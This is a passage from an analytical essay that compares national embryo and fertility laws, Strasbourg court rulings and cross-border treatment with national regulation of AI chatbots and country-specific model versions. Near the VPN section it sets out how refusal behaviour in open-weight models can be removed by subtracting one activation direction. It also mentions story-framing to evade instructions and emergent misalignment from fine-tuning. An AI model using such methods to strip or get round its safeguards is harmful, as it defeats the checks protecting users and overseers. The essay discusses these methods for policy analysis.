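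The most familiar explanation for Germany's strict law is that the memory of doctors who experimented on prisoners and killed disabled people made Germans wary of science that uses human life as material. But Israel's generous support of IVF is also usually explained partly as a response to the loss of so many families in the Nazi genocide. If the same events can explain both a strict law and a permissive one, they are better evidence of how people defend their laws than of which law a country will adopt.

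Doctors clearly influenced how laws worked in practice. In Germany they first applied the Act more strictly than many lawyers now think necessary, and later more liberally, while its limits on fertilisation stayed the same. Professional power is therefore a better explanation of how a statute's application changes after it passes than of why parliament passed it. Six cases are too few to separate these causes, several of which operate at once in every country. Still, the comparison gives reason not to treat a national rule as a direct expression of what a nation believes.

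### Attempts at a common rule

The Council of Europe tried to set common standards in the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention after the Spanish city where states signed it in April 1997. Article 18 requires any country that allows embryo research to ensure "adequate protection of the embryo", but does not define "adequate". It also bans creating embryos for research. Article 27 lets any country give people or embryos more protection than the Convention requires.

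More than half of the Council's members signed at the ceremony, but Clinica's *Europe divided on bioethics convention* reported that Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom did not. Switzerland joined later. Britain had been closely involved in the drafting, and the working party that prepared the text had a British chairman, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. The obstacle usually cited is that the Convention bans creating embryos for research, while British law allows it under licence. A health minister gave the UK Parliament a more cautious reason in March 2004, saying that the Convention covered complex questions on which domestic policy was still unsettled. Britain had still not signed by November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's list of signatures (2025).

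The ban on creating embryos probably mattered. None of the three countries that the Strasbourg court identified as allowing the practice has ratified the Convention. Sweden signed it in 1997, and Belgium never signed.

Many Germans thought the Convention protected people too little. DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* describes fierce controversy in Germany, partly because the text allows research, under strict conditions, on people who cannot consent. Critics also thought it protected embryos too little. DRZE reports that most ethicists and legal experts now consider the broadest criticism mistaken. Article 27 would have let Germany keep all its stricter rules, so ratifying would have changed little in German law, but opponents did not want their country to endorse a lower standard. Britain, by contrast, would have had to change its law or enter a reservation. A common minimum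 like this requires legal changes almost entirely from permissive countries, which helps explain why the most permissive ones stayed out.

About thirty states have ratified the convention, and the Treaty Database's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* shows that states are still joining, with Armenia ratifying in October 2025. The Council made no further rules on embryos. A working party reported in 2003 that Europeans broadly agreed that embryos in the laboratory needed protection but still differed fundamentally over their status. A 2005 protocol on biomedical research excluded laboratory embryos.

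The United Nations had even less success with cloning, in which scientists make an embryo with the same genes as an existing person. Nearly every government opposed cloning to produce a baby, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban it. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the ban to cover cloned embryos for research as well. Countries that allowed or planned such research would not accept that, and in 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter.

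Governments gave up on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration. The UN General Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members supported it. Germany, Italy and the United States voted for it. Britain, Belgium and China voted against, and Iran, Egypt and Turkey abstained. The Assembly asked states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments that saw no incompatibility in cloning embryos for research could continue to allow it, as Britain did.

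The larger loss was a narrow treaty against cloning babies. States agreed on that ban but failed to make it binding law, because one side would accept it only together with a rule on embryos that the other rejected. Negotiators working on AI could face the same problem if, for example, they tied a widely supported limit on sexual content for children to a disputed limit on blasphemy.

### How the Strasbourg court leaves room for disagreement

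Countries that could not agree on a common rule are still subject to the same court, the European Court of Human Rights. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. A government may interfere with it only under a law, for an aim the article lists, such as protecting morals or the rights of others, and only if the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". When the Court applies this last condition, it leaves states some latitude on questions where they disagree morally, known as the margin of appreciation. The judges decide how much latitude the case calls for and then ask whether the legislature struck a fair balance within it.

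*Evans v United Kingdom* (2007) shows how the European Court of Human Rights decides how much freedom to leave each country. In November 2001, Natallie Evans and her partner created six embryos, two weeks before surgeons removed her ovaries because of cancer. The couple later separated, and he withdrew his consent. British law let either partner withdraw consent until an embryo was placed in the womb, so Evans lost her only chance of having a genetic child.

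The Court allows a country a narrower margin when a case concerns an especially important part of a person's existence or identity, which seemed to favour Evans. But it allows a wider margin when European countries have reached no consensus, when the question is morally sensitive, or when a government has to balance one person's rights against another's, and all three applied here. The Court voted 13 to 4 to allow Britain a wide margin and uphold the law. The majority valued a rule that both partners had known in advance, and noted the long public debate behind it. The four dissenters thought that a rule without exceptions had not balanced the two interests at all, since Evans's loss was permanent and her former partner could still have children. Israeli judges had favoured the woman in a similar conflict, *Nachmani*.

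In *S.H. and Others v Austria* (2011), the Court had to decide how much agreement between countries counts as a consensus. Two infertile couples challenged a law that banned egg donation and allowed sperm donation for insemination but not for IVF. A smaller panel of the Court ruled for the couples in 2010. The Grand Chamber, which rehears the most important cases, reversed that ruling by 13 votes to 4. It acknowledged a clear trend in Europe towards allowing donation, but thought the trend too recent to narrow the margin decisively. It also judged the law as of 1999, when Austria's constitutional court had upheld it. The dissenters called that artificial, and pointed out that only eight of 39 countries surveyed in 1998 had banned egg donation.

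In the third case, Adelina Parrillo wanted to donate embryos to research. She and her partner had frozen five in 2002. A bomb in Iraq killed him in November 2003 while he was reporting on the war, and Law 40 came into force four months later. She decided not to use the embryos herself and asked the clinic to release them for stem cell research, which the law prohibited. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against her by sixteen votes to one.

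The judges accepted that the embryos contained part of Parrillo's biological identity, so Article 8 applied. But she was not trying to become a parent, and they did not regard donating embryos to science as one of the article's core rights. They also found no European consensus, since only 17 of the 40 countries surveyed allowed the research. That finding depends on including the 16 countries that had no rules. Among the 24 that did, 17 allowed it, or about 71%. The judges did not decide whether an embryo is one of the "others" whose rights a state may protect, and so avoided the question on which Europeans disagreed most.

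### What the margin does not excuse

States with a wide margin must still meet some requirements. The Court examines whether the legislature considered the competing interests, and in Parrillo's case it relied on records of the debates over Law 40. In the Austrian case, it held that moral unease alone cannot justify a complete ban on a fertility technique. It also told governments to keep such laws under review as science and society change. Austria legalised egg donation in 2015, although domestic litigation had also put pressure on its parliament.

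The law must also be coherent. In *Costa and Pavan v Italy* (2012), a couple who carried a serious genetic disease wanted to test their embryos for it. Italy banned such testing but would have allowed the woman to abort a fetus with the same disease. The Court found this inconsistent and ruled for the couple.

Parrillo also complained that the law was inconsistent, because Italian scientists could use stem cells from embryos destroyed abroad while she could not donate her own embryos. The judges answered that using existing cells differs from destroying an embryo, and that the inconsistency did not affect her directly. Under this reasoning, a requirement that laws be consistent protects people only from inconsistencies that directly affect them, which is a fairly low standard for a government to meet.

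Critics think the Court asks too little of states. Sanderson (2013) argues that Austria's ban was broader than the state's legitimate interests could justify. The dissenting judges in the Austrian case feared that the Court was using the margin to avoid close scrutiny, although part of its job is to make the protection of rights more uniform across Europe.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has been less deferential. In *Artavia Murillo v Costa Rica* (2012), it ruled against a national ban on IVF, holding that an embryo is not a person under the American Convention on Human Rights and that conception occurs only when the embryo implants in the womb. The ruling protected infertile couples in Costa Rica, but it did so by rejecting the belief behind the ban. The Strasbourg judges have generally avoided rejecting such beliefs, which makes it easier for countries that disagree about embryos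 to accept the same court.

### Minorities inside each country

The most serious objection to letting each country decide is that it fails people who disagree with their own country's law. Parrillo's view of embryos would have been unremarkable in Sweden, but Italy banned embryo research and no court would overturn the ban. A court in Florence questioned it in 2012, but the Constitutional Court postponed that case until the Strasbourg court had ruled on Parrillo's. The Strasbourg court deferred to the Italian legislature, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court also left the ban in place, holding that the choice belonged to parliament. The referendum that might have changed the law had already failed because too few people voted.

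Some people who disagree with their country's law can travel to avoid it. The Strasbourg judges noted that Austrian law did not stop couples from seeking treatment abroad. The dissenting judges replied that this ignored the cost and did not justify banning egg donation at home. They added that if egg donation endangered children, it would still do so when couples went abroad for it.

Defenders of the margin reply that a uniform rule would also overrule a minority, probably a larger one. If the Court had required every country to allow research on donated embryos, it would have overruled Germans and Italians who believe that such research kills human beings, and they could not have voted the judges out. The Court itself argues that because national authorities are in closer contact with their societies, they are usually better placed than an international judge to assess what morals require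 there. Dissenters can also keep working for change at home, as infertile Italians did when they won back the use of donated eggs.

That reply is convincing for people who have another route to change. Italian couples could rely on a constitutional right to health, and many people shared their problem. Parrillo's claim had weaker legal support, but she got a hearing because the Court insisted on reasons and coherence. A user would have no such hearing if a developer let each government choose the values of its local chatbot and provided no independent appeal.

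People who regard embryos as persons can also be a minority, and the margin of appreciation protects them no more in Britain than it protected Parrillo in Italy. Evans had first argued that destroying her embryos would violate their right to life. The Court unanimously rejected that claim because it leaves each state to decide when the right to life begins, and English law gives an embryo no such right.

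## When people and products cross borders to escape a rule

People who oppose their own country's law can often go to another country. How well it works for countries to have different laws therefore depends partly on how difficult and expensive it is to leave, and on what travellers bring home.

### How treatment and research cross a border

A German woman who needs a donated egg cannot get one in Germany, but she can fly to a clinic in Spain and come home pregnant. Some people use services in several countries. *Commercial Surrogacy* describes how a male couple might get eggs from South Africa and have a clinic in Georgia create the embryos and recruit a surrogate (a woman who carries a child for someone else). The couple would then fly her to the United States to give birth.

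Doctors also send embryos across borders separately from the parents. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, moved the nucleus of one woman's egg into another woman's egg to avoid passing on an inherited disease. US regulators had not authorised the procedure. He sent the resulting embryo to Mexico for transfer to the mother's uterus, and she gave birth in 2016.

The evidence on scientists consists mostly of individual cases. Roger Pedersen, a prominent American stem cell researcher, left San Francisco for Cambridge in 2001, when the future of US federal funding was in doubt. Other scientists stay and import stem cells. Destroying embryos for research is a crime in Germany, but scientists there may, with a permit, import stem cells that foreign laboratories took from embryos before a set date.

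### What the patient surveys found

The most detailed survey of travelling patients is a 2010 study by the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), a professional body. For one month, 46 clinics in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland gave foreign patients a questionnaire, and 1,230 patients completed it. Italians made up 31.8% of them, Germans 14.4%, the Dutch 12.1% and the French 8.7%.

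More than half of the patients gave the law at home as a reason for travelling. The share was 80.2% among Germans, 71.6% among Norwegians, 70.6% among Italians and 64.5% among the French. British patients were more likely than others to blame poor access to treatment. *Commercial Surrogacy* cites an estimate that 11,000 to 14,000 patients underwent 24,000 to 30,000 cross-border treatment cycles within Europe in 2010.

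ESHRE's later registry report, *ART in Europe, 2019*, counted 33,003 cross-border cycles in 13 countries, up from 21,792 the year before. More than half used donated eggs. Only 13.8% of patients reportedly travelled because the treatment was illegal at home, while 43% wanted cheaper treatment. These figures don't show that restrictive laws had stopped mattering, because Belgium and Denmark, two of the six destinations in the earlier survey, supplied no figures for 2019, and ESHRE considered the data on patients' home countries too incomplete to support any conclusion.

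All these numbers come from clinics that patients reached, so they leave out anyone who could not afford the trip or gave up on having a child. They cannot show how many people a law deterred. For example, 4,000 couples leaving a country each year for a banned treatment could be most of the 5,000 who wanted it, in which case the ban largely failed, or a small share of 50,000, in which case it largely succeeded.

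### Italian patients before and after Law 40

Until Law 40, Italian couples could get donor treatment at home. According to *Italian law on medically assisted reproduction*, the number of Italian couples going abroad then nearly tripled in a single year. Some of the information on these couples came from campaigners against the law, who had a reason to look for large numbers, but the 2010 survey also found more Italians than any other nationality.

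At least 4,000 Italian couples went abroad for fertility treatment in 2011. Half went for donor treatment and half for treatment that was also available in Italy. The Constitutional Court had already removed the three-embryo limit by then, so the law no longer explained most of the second group's journeys. Some of these couples may have distrusted Italian clinics after years of restrictions, or followed a route that others had recommended.

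Clinics in Italy have carried out more than 16,000 cycles with donated eggs since the ban on donor treatment ended in 2014, but Italy still has too few donors, according to *Exploring the pros and cons of new approaches for gamete cross-border donation*. Law 40 continues to punish trade in eggs, sperm and embryos, according to *20 Years Since the Enactment of Italian Law No. 40/2004*, whereas Spanish clinics may compensate donors for their time and discomfort. Italian clinics can import frozen eggs, or send the man's sperm abroad to fertilise fresh eggs and then import the embryos. Many patients therefore no longer need to travel, but their treatment still depends on another country's more permissive rule about payment.

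Italy also still excludes female couples from IVF. In May 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that when such a couple has IVF abroad, both women can be the child's legal parents, International IDEA (2025) reports. The ruling left the exclusion in place, so Italian law now recognises families formed through a treatment that these couples cannot have in Italy.

### Does travel relieve the conflict or empty the law?

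The ethicist Guido Pennings calls travel for treatment a safety valve. In this view, the majority can keep the law it believes in while the minority gets what it needs elsewhere. A 2010 commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity, quotes his view that tolerating such journeys "shows a healthy degree of relativism".

Critics reply that a few people buy their way out of a rule that still binds everyone else. The same commentary quotes a Turkish practitioner who thought the government hypocritical for tolerating travel to Northern Cyprus. He said this was like making it illegal to kill a man in Turkey but telling people to go and do it in Cyprus. His comparison works for someone who believes the act wrongs a victim, but it has less force against a rule meant only to express how a particular community wants to live.

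Critics are partly right that travel favours the rich. Treatment abroad costs thousands of euros, and couples must also take time off work. But many of the patients in the 2019 figures went abroad looking for a lower price, so travel made treatment more affordable for them.

Travel can also move the risks to other people. Egg donation and surrogacy carry medical risks, so a country that bans them while its citizens buy them elsewhere protects only its own women. Grotti (2026), in *Inizia in Grecia il maxiprocesso all'utero in affitto*, reports on the trial of the managers of Greece's best-known surrogacy clinic, whom prosecutors accuse of human trafficking on an industrial scale. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, the foreign couples who paid the clinic were relying on a regulator that had missed serious abuse.

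Italy's experience gives some reason to doubt that the safety valve of travel helps strict laws last, though both its defenders and its critics tend to assume it does. About 2,000 couples went abroad in 2011 to avoid the ban on donor treatment, and the ban ended three years later. The ban on embryo research, which gave few patients a reason to travel, is still in force. Infertile couples also had a stronger legal claim than people who wanted to donate embryos for research, so travel may not be what weakened the ban, but the comparison shows that people who can leave may still fight the law at home.

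### Punishing citizens for treatment abroad

Newspapers reported that 2,000 to 3,000 Turkish patients a year were going to Northern Cyprus for the donor treatment that Turkey bans, often with discreet help from clinics at home. In March 2010 the health ministry prohibited such referrals. A clinic would close for three months after a first violation and permanently after a second, and the staff involved would lose their certificates. Officials would report the patient, the donor and any intermediary to prosecutors under an existing law against obscuring a child's ancestry, which carries one to three years in prison.

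A pregnancy from a donated egg looks like any other, and Turkish couples who use donors usually keep it secret. The commentary's author therefore thought the rule was aimed mainly at clinics. If so, it could work as intended even if no patient ever went to court, but it would also deprive patients of advice and preparatory care before they travelled.

Atabay and Kıbrıs (2022) argue in *Multiple Perspectives on Surrogacy and In-Vitro Fertilization in Turkey* that the regulation had no criminal penalty of its own, so prosecutors would drop the cases. A November 2018 law added prison sentences. Atabay and Kıbrıs report that the number of Turks looking for surrogates abroad has still risen dramatically, though they cite largely news stories and online advertisements as evidence.

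Italy extended its ban on surrogacy to citizens abroad in October 2024. The change was narrower than its supporters' term "universal crime" suggests. *Estensione della punibilità e limiti costituzionali* (Cuccuru, 2026) explains that Italians could already be prosecuted for surrogacy abroad if the justice minister requested it or an injured party complained. The new law removes that condition. The penalty is still three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million.

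Cuccuru expects couples to keep travelling for surrogacy but to hide it. She argues that the short prison term makes this a minor offence, which judges may excuse or divert from trial. She adds that over 100,000 clandestine abortions took place in the last year of Italy's criminal ban on abortion. However, a fine of €600,000 would ruin most families, so even a small chance of conviction might deter them. Surrogacy is also harder to hide than an abortion or a donated egg, because the parents come home with a baby and a foreign birth certificate and usually ask an Italian official to register the birth.

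Much of the dispute is therefore about the child's legal status. In 2025 the Constitutional Court declined to apply the law to children born before it took effect. EAPIL's *The Italian Supreme Court on Surrogacy and Filiation Status Abroad* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Supreme Court's First Civil Chamber asked for a possible ruling by the full civil bench on whether a judge should have to weigh each child's interests before a child born through surrogacy abroad is recognized. ANSA's *Over 50 couples to appeal agst surrogacy universal crime* (2024) reported that, within a month of the law's passage, more than 50 couples were preparing to challenge it.

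Nobody appears to have measured how many journeys the Turkish or Italian rules prevented. Destination countries may have more control, because they can turn foreigners away. British surrogacy, for example, is open only to citizens and residents, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Italy faces backlash over surrogacy and LGBTQ families*.

### Virtual private networks, foreign services and open-weight models

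An AI user can escape a national rule without travelling. A virtual private network (VPN) sends internet traffic through a computer in another country, so websites treat the user as being there. In April 2023, OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, rose significantly.

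Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared software developers in Italy with others in Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of their software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the block, from a norm of about 2.4%, and then recovered. They attribute the dip mainly to time spent getting round the block. But total activity did not fall, and the recovery could also have come from developers going back to working without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that VPN searches returned to normal when the block ended. This is consistent with people having wanted a VPN for ChatGPT, but the paper's data could not show who used one.

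While ChatGPT was blocked in Italy in 2023, some Italians could still use an OpenAI model without a VPN, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on one and was still available. A rule against one named product may not cover other products that use the same model, including services run from countries with no interest in enforcing the rule.

Open-weight models are harder still to control, because once people have copied the file there is no central service to cut off. Users can also change how the model behaves. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusing a request depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. They averaged that activity over harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction r. Replacing each internal state x with

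x′ = x − (r · x) r

removes whatever part of x lies along r. The altered models rarely refused, and kept most of their other abilities. A government that requires a model to refuse certain requests cannot rely on that refusal surviving publication.

Companies have undone national restrictions in a similar way. In February 2025 the American firm Perplexity retrained R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China, and published the new version. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, but a user can rent access from a foreign host or run a smaller model on a laptop.

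### What changes when leaving takes minutes

Foreign chatbots are cheap to use, which strengthens the case for the safety valve in one respect. A student with little money can reach one almost as easily as a rich student can, so the objection that only the wealthy can escape a rule is much weaker. A smaller inequality remains because people differ in technical skill and hardware.

The complaint that the law is only symbolic becomes stronger for AI, because embryo law is effective partly due to the expense and effort of travel. Yet people don't always evade a rule just because they can. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe an experiment in which researchers gave Chinese internet users a way round censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information, but access combined with encouragement to use it did, and it changed their political beliefs. But when China suddenly blocked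 Instagram, people turned to tools that got round the block. A government that blocks a chatbot people already rely on should expect many to get round it, while a rule that sets the default for a new product may hold for most people even if it is easy to evade.

Children are a harder case for AI regulation because a fourteen-year-old can use a VPN to reach a foreign chatbot, while foreign fertility clinics treat adults who chose to travel. The risk also falls on different people. Surrogates abroad bear much of the danger when Italians evade the surrogacy ban, but bad advice from an unregulated chatbot harms the teenager who takes it at home.

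A state could respond by punishing the user, as Turkey did. Since September 2025 Russia has fined people who deliberately search for material on its list of extremist content, including through a VPN. To enforce such a rule, the authorities have to find out what people read in private, which is a serious intrusion for the sake of keeping a chatbot's opinions out of the country.

### When the rejected product comes to the community

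Crossing borders works as a safety valve only if the people who stay behind can still live under the rule they chose. Embryo law mostly allows this, because Spanish clinics treat only the Italians who want treatment. But children conceived abroad do come home, which matters to a community that worries about lineage.

AI products often reach people who did not ask for them. In 2025 Meta added its assistant to WhatsApp in Europe, and Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether the company had imposed it on users. Someone who objects to chatbots and never looks for one may now find one in the app she uses to talk to her family. Letting dissenters leave does not help her, because she supports the local rule and is now the one who has to avoid the product. If that takes a different phone or a paid filter, then again only people who can afford it will be able to escape.

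Governments can more easily regulate AI products that foreign companies bring into a country than models that residents seek out themselves. A company that wants to reach a whole population needs app stores, advertisers and usually a local office, all of which a government can fine or restrict, while a person looking for a forbidden model may only need to download a file. The EU's AI Act covers some foreign providers when people in the EU use their systems' output.

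A country could control what reaches people by default and tolerate those who look for something else. Turkey's 2010 rule may have been similar, aimed at clinics more than patients. This approach would help the father in Amman who doesn't want certain answers on his family's phones, but his children could get around it once they learned to use a VPN.

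## Making country versions of one AI system

A government that wants to control what chatbots tell people by default can ask a developer for a country version, which adapts a model used worldwide to that country's language, law or values. This is the nearest AI equivalent of a national embryo law. But German clinics work only under German law, while a country version usually depends on a foreign company that also serves neighbouring countries.

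Whoever commissions a country version has to establish who may ask for a change and on what grounds, choose a technical method, test the result, and decide what to tell users. The choice of method limits all the other steps.

### Instructions, filters and further training

Standing instructions are the cheapest way to make a country version. A ministry might tell the model to reply in Estonian, give the local emergency number and avoid discussing court cases in progress. It could also attach a curriculum or a legal code for the model to consult. Instructions can change the model's language, its tone, the information available to it and the topics it avoids, but its earlier training limits how well they work. The model may return to its usual answers in a long conversation, and users can sometimes get around an instruction, for example by presenting a forbidden question as part of a story.

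A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores each question before the main model receives it, or each answer before the user does. If the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the text, replaces it or adds a notice. Filters can block a topic, but they cannot make the remaining answers more sympathetic to local beliefs. A strict threshold also blocks text that the filter was not meant to stop. For example, a filter for homosexuality might block a question about HIV treatment or the life of Alan Turing.

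Further training changes the model's tendencies, including on questions that nobody thought to list. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the developer trains on examples of preferred replies but leaves each of the model's large tables of parameters, W, as it is and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the correction holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A company can therefore keep one worldwide model and a small file for each country.

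The drawback of further training is that training on one subject can alter behaviour on others. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Further training is also the hardest of these methods for outsiders to inspect, because a journalist who obtains a set of instructions can read them but would learn nothing from reading a file of 65,536 numbers.

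### Testing a version

The obvious way to test a country version is to ask it and the worldwide version the same questions. Some questions should cover the topics the ministry wanted to change, but many more should cover other topics. Testers need to ask in every local language and in English, because a model tuned on Arabic examples may still give its old answers in English. Reviewers from the country's minorities should also mark the answers, since they are the most likely to notice what the country version leaves out.

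If reviewers find no failures in 300 randomly chosen questions, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A service that handles a million such questions could still fail on nearly 10,000. This estimate applies only to questions like those in the test.

Test results also go out of date when a company replaces its model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the releases of GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Also in March, the company retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and automatically continued existing conversations on newer models. A ministry that approved a version in February would have had to test again within weeks. A correction trained for one model also doesn't generally work on the next.

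### What OpenAI lets a country change

*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, which OpenAI published on 6 February 2026, sets out its policy on adapting ChatGPT to different countries. This "localisation" may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If ChatGPT has to leave something out by law, it must tell the user in each reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It must also identify anything added.

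These promises depend on a ranking of instructions in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, rank second, followed by instructions from whoever builds a service on the model, then instructions from the user. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model may drop them when the context suggests it should. Localisation may override only the guidelines, so a local version could adopt a more formal style but could not argue one side of a political dispute to suit a ministry's preference.

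This limit has an exception for legal compliance. A government that cannot get a change on cultural grounds can require it by law, which leaves the notice to users as the main protection. The limit on localisation and the promise of transparency also cover only the products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. The company encourages businesses that build on its models, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts, to follow the same principles, but does not require it. A ministry that runs its own chatbot on an OpenAI model could therefore be free to ignore them. OpenAI points out that users can always turn to its consumer products, but this helps only people who suspect that their local version has left something out.

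In every deployment, OpenAI prohibits using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or to erode participation in civic processes. A state chatbot that steered a whole population towards its ruler's opinions would arguably breach the rule on manipulation, but OpenAI would decide whether it did. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says that the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. However, further training can bias a model just as effectively as system messages can.

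### The Estonian school app

The best-documented country version is a study app for Estonian teenagers. It is part of AI Leap, a national programme that covers all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students. Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI tailored the app together, using ChatGPT Edu, the edition for schools and universities. The Estonian Language Institute helps improve the models' Estonian. AI Leap's chief executive, Ivo Visak, wants the app to tell a distressed student about Estonia's 112 emergency line and local youth services, because generic advice might be to call 911.

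The largest change is in how the app teaches. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, if a student requests an essay on the Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for. It replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and keeps its answers short. Staff continuously test it against 19 criteria written by Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes, and adjust it when it falls short. About 900 students tried it before the national release. Parliament had to change the law in December 2025 because schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons. Another law makes a student's chats private correspondence, so teachers cannot read them without the student's consent.

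This procedure is a good model for other countries. It is much less informative about moral disagreement, because the criteria Apolitical describes concern tutoring. An app could help students plan their work and explain their reasoning and still treat religious belief in a way the Indonesian parent would reject.

Visak acknowledged the problem when he told the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments, that "this technology is the face of its makers." The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics examined the programme in the first half of 2026 and identified 12 risks, which AI Leap lists on its website. One is "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign provider conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state, and another is that an app built entirely in Estonia might be less capable and less secure. So a small country may have to choose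 between a good tutor and full control over what it teaches.

Students have not been very enthusiastic. By March 2026, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that ChatGPT Edu reached over 20,000 Estonian students, presumably counting everyone with access. The 182 students who rated the app gave it 3.07 out of 5, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a later OpenAI report on AI in schools. Aivo Vaske, an AI expert, had predicted in ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* that students would use other models if this one did not help with homework. Even a well-made country version can lose its users to the worldwide product, which they can use without a VPN.

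The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of the app's effect on learning. In its later report, OpenAI advises governments to insist on independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. That advice would be worth applying to values as well as exam results.

### The reported Emirati version

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported on a more contentious project. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, cites OpenAI officials as saying that the new version is for use by the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

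The controversial details come from unnamed sources, who told Albergotti that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, to tune the chatbot to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, though OpenAI may not have agreed to this. Details were still unsettled, and Albergotti described content restrictions only as a possibility. He also reported that the worldwide ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law prohibits an answer.

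The parties have close financial ties. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and an investment firm backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) had launched its programme for governments with the aim of spreading "democratic AI", which it said included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The programme's first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies with no political parties.

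The partnership has since grown. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi firm named OpenAI partner* reports that since August 2026 business customers have had the option of having OpenAI's models process their requests inside the UAE. In November, Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI, on government services, energy, investment and education. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* describes a related pilot in which AI helps check applications to import food and officials make the final decisions. These reports neither confirm nor rule out a chatbot with a political line. Such a chatbot would matter most if the government used it to answer the public, because residents who needed a permit could hardly avoid it.

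### China's content rules and the American purchasing order

China sets requirements by law rather than relying on negotiation with a foreign developer. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among many other things, content that incites subversion of state power. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules do not cover companies and research institutes that use AI without offering it to the public.

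A technical standard from February 2024 turned these duties into tests. Providers must reject any source of training text in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. They must also keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about Chinese politics, history and religion, so a model that refuses every sensitive subject cannot pass.

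These thresholds make the rule checkable, but they allow many unnecessary refusals. If 100 of every 10,000 questions are forbidden, a model that only just met both thresholds would refuse 95 of those and 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones, so 84% of its refusals would be mistakes. The share should be lower in practice, because everyday questions about cooking or algebra are easier to recognise as harmless than the permitted questions in the test.

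In the United States, Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma that these models must not favour. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can still sell other models to private customers.

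A supplier can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing its instructions, specifications or test results, without handing over the model's parameters. This is a useful precedent because two people who disagree about what is neutral can still check whether a company has published its instructions. The weakness is that the order itself defines which ideas count as ideology, and its list includes systemic racism, which many American social scientists regard as an established fact. The order could also affect people outside the government, because a developer may find it cheaper to change one model for everybody than to maintain a federal edition.

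### A question about gay rights in Uganda

Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes promoting homosexuality with up to 20 years in prison. A nineteen-year-old in Kampala might ask a chatbot whether gay people should have the same rights as everyone else.

The developer first has to decide what the law forbids. Encouraging someone to have gay sex clearly falls under the Act, but describing the Act and the arguments about it may not. A company lawyer who faces a severe penalty for one mistake and none for excessive caution will probably read the law broadly, as German doctors at first did with the Embryo Protection Act. The chatbot could then be more restrictive than parliament intended.

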